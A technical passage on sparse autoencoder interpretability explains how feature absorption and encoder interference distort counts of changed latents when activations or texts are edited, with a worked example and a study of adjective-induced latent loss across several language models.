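Absorption can make the count of changed latents too high, or make an edit do nothing at all:

- Changing "short" to "small" should take two changes, one latent off and another on. If the latent for "small" hasn't absorbed the letter, the general "starts with S" latent must come on too. That makes three changes, although the first letter is the same.
- Switching off the "starts with S" latent on the word "short" has no effect, because the latent is already off. Removing the letter means switching off the "short" latent, which removes the rest of the word's meaning as well.

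Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their test probably underestimates absorption, because it only counts cases where the general latent is completely off and a single other latent takes its place.

### Encoding the edited activation again

In absorption, the encoder has learned to keep a latent off for certain inputs. An edit can also switch off a latent by accident. Before its nonlinear step, the encoder computes a pre-activation for each latent $j$ from its encoder row $e_j$ and bias $b_j$:

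$$a_j = e_j \cdot h + b_j.$$

If we add $\Delta$ times the decoder direction of latent $i$, so that $h' = h + \Delta d_i$, this becomes

$$a'_j = a_j + \Delta\,(e_j \cdot d_i).$$

An edit along $d_i$ meant to change only latent $i$ also shifts every other latent whose encoder row overlaps with $d_i$. When there are more latents than dimensions, at least one encoder row must overlap with another latent's direction, unless some rows don't respond to their own latents' directions. Two unrelated directions of length 1 in 512 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.04, so adding 10 units of one latent would shift a typical other latent by about 0.4. That could switch off a weakly active latent or switch on one just below its threshold.

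The three-direction example shows the effect at full strength. Let each encoder row equal the corresponding decoder direction, with no bias and a ReLU. Start with the activation $d_2$ and add 2 units of $d_1$. The overlap between any two of the directions is −½, so the second latent's pre-activation falls by 1:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code before the edit | 0 | 1 | 0 |
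| Code as we wrote it | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pre-activations after the edit | 1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Code on re-encoding | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

We changed one latent, but two have changed after re-encoding. Latent 2 is now off, and latent 1 is 1.5 instead of 2.

The encoder causes this error. The edited activation is exactly $2d_1 + d_2$, and a method that searched for the sparsest exact code would return (2, 1, 0), the code we wrote. The encoder's code, (1.5, 0, 0), decodes to a point 0.87 away from the activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step and one nonlinear step can't recover every sparse code, even when the activation contains enough information to do so. The set of active latents therefore depends on the encoder even when the dictionary stays the same.

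Encoding the edit vector by itself does not reliably show which latents the edit changed. In the example, an edit that removes latent 2 is the vector $-d_2$. Its pre-activations are ½, −1 and ½, so the encoder activates latents 1 and 3 at ½ each and leaves latent 2 at zero. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) found a further problem with real encoders. Steering vectors are much shorter than ordinary activations and lack components that activations always have. For one steering vector in the paper, the encoder's bias largely determined which latents became active.

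### How many latents an adjective switches off

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) changed the text instead of the activation. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" to a sentence about a shovel should switch on some latents for the colour and leave the shovel's latents on.

They wrote 200 sequences that each start with a noun and add up to five compatible adjectives, such as colours, sizes and conditions. Each phrase went into the sentence "This is a ___." They recorded which latents were active on the noun itself and calculated the share of the original ones that were lost:

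$$\text{lost share} = \frac{\text{latents active for the noun alone but not with the adjectives}}{\text{latents active for the noun alone}}.$$

They did this for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-7B, using public residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 to 262,000 latents.

Adding adjectives to a noun typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone. This share rose with more adjectives, but the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. With a single adjective, the loss was smaller in early layers and levelled off at around 50% in deeper ones. If 60 latents were active for "shovel", about 30 of them would be off for "yellow shovel" in a deep layer, not counting any latents that had turned on.

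A person would call this one change. Some of the loss may have little to do with yellowness, since adding the adjective also moves the noun to a later position and changes the word before the noun. But any real counterfactual sentence that adds a word has these effects too, so a search that compares two such sentences would start from dozens of differences.

Under simpler conditions, SAEs can behave as Bolik and colleagues expected. They trained SAEs on artificial activations made by adding up known, nearly perpendicular directions. When two features were present together, SAEs with enough latents mostly activated the same latents that each feature activated on its own.

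For TopK SAEs, some loss is unavoidable because each latent that turns on must displace another. If $k$ is 64 and "yellow" turns on five new latents, five others must turn off, whatever they represent. This applies to the GPT-2 SAEs in the study, but not to those for Gemma, Llama or Mistral, which can vary the number of active latents.

### Possible causes of the losses

The explanation closest to the arithmetic above is interference, in which the directions the adjective adds overlap with the encoder rows of the noun's latents. In an appendix, Bolik and colleagues tested this by adding a random mixture of up to 2,000 decoder directions to a noun's activation and re-encoding the result. They repeated this 50 times for each noun, with weights that were all positive, all negative or mixed.

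In the Gemma models, mixtures with only positive weights switched off latents about as often as real adjectives did in some early and middle layers. These edits did not lower any latent's value, so the result shows that adding to some latents can switch off others. But the simulated losses did not increase with depth as the real ones did. Mixtures with negative or mixed weights caused little loss in Gemma and a great deal in GPT-2, Llama and Mistral, although real adjectives caused similar losses in all of them. Bolik and colleagues conclude that interference probably contributes to the losses but does not fully explain them.

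The simulation only roughly approximates the effect of an adjective. It rescaled every mixture to the length of the original activation, so the edit was as large as the activation itself. The word "yellow" presumably adds a smaller and much less random vector. The results therefore show that interference can switch off many latents, but not how many it switches off in ordinary text.

Absorption is another possible cause, because a latent for "yellow shovel" could replace one for "shovel". The Gemma SAEs use Matryoshka training, which is known to reduce absorption, yet their losses followed broadly the same pattern as those of the other SAEs. Bolik and colleagues take this as evidence against absorption as the main cause. But no model had SAEs trained both with and without Matryoshka, so a difference between the models could have hidden an effect of the training method.

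They also found that about 60% of the lost latents in the middle layers of the smallest Gemma model had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. At the point of loss, about 80% of these had a pre-activation near zero on the noun, and few were strongly negative. In Mistral-7B, by contrast, almost all of them were negative. In Gemma, at least, the adjective seems to remove the signal that had activated the latent instead of adding a strong signal against it. Some of this information may still be available to the model, since later layers can also use what earlier layers passed on at other positions.

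### Counting the edit as written

When we write an edit, we can still count the latents whose values we chose to change, which is how the limit of $k$ latents worked in the name-swapping test. We need the encoder only once, to find the original values, so its errors on the edited activation can't affect the count.

There is a good argument for this. In the three-direction example, the written code was right and the re-encoded one was wrong. But the later layers of a network receive the activation, not the written code, and they may read it much as the encoder does. If they pass each concept's readout through a ReLU, they also compute 1.5, 0 and 0, and concept 2 is absent from their computation. Whether the edit changed one concept or two then depends on how the network reads the activation, which neither way of counting latents can determine.

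Counting the latents changed by an edit as written therefore measures the size of the intervention, and its side effects have to be measured separately. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures them by adding one unit of a single decoder direction and counting how many latents in a later SAE change by more than a threshold. Every edit in that study changes one latent as written, but the number of later latents affected can vary.

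Counting after re-encoding includes some of these side effects, but it relies on the encoder for activations that may be unlike its training data. It also requires defining a change. With a ReLU encoder, almost any edit slightly shifts nearly all the active latents, so a strict L0 count could be 60 or more for an edit to one latent. Counting only the latents that switch on or off avoids this, but it includes a fall from 0.01 to 0 while ignoring a fall from 5 to 1. With a TopK encoder, the number of switches is always even, because each latent that switches on replaces one that switches off.

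### Choosing a dictionary for the task

Leask and colleagues recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and using the one that best suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly see an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide up the activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses. On this view, it doesn't matter that another SAE would give a different count, just as the number of changed columns in a bank's data depends on which columns someone chose to include.

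For a test about colours and shapes, the SAE with six separate latents is better because its count of changed latents shows whether one attribute changed or two. A large SAE might be better for a task in which "Einstein" is the natural unit. Leask and colleagues found no size that was best in all their tests. When they used a single latent to detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, the effect of dictionary size varied between datasets.

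Under this approach, the count depends on both the edit and the particular SAE. Reporting that two latents changed means little without the SAE's size, type and training run, and counts from different SAEs aren't comparable. We also have to choose the SAE before searching for the edit. If we try ten SAEs and report the one that needs the fewest changes, we may have found the one whose latents happen to combine the things we wanted to change.

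More repeatable SAEs would make the choice less arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several training runs and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Nelson and colleagues report that their modified SAEs are more stable and more accurate than standard TopK SAEs. But if absorption lowers the training loss in every run, it would persist even if all the runs learned the same latents. Every run could then produce the same "short" latent, and every count for "short" to "small" would include the same unnecessary third change.
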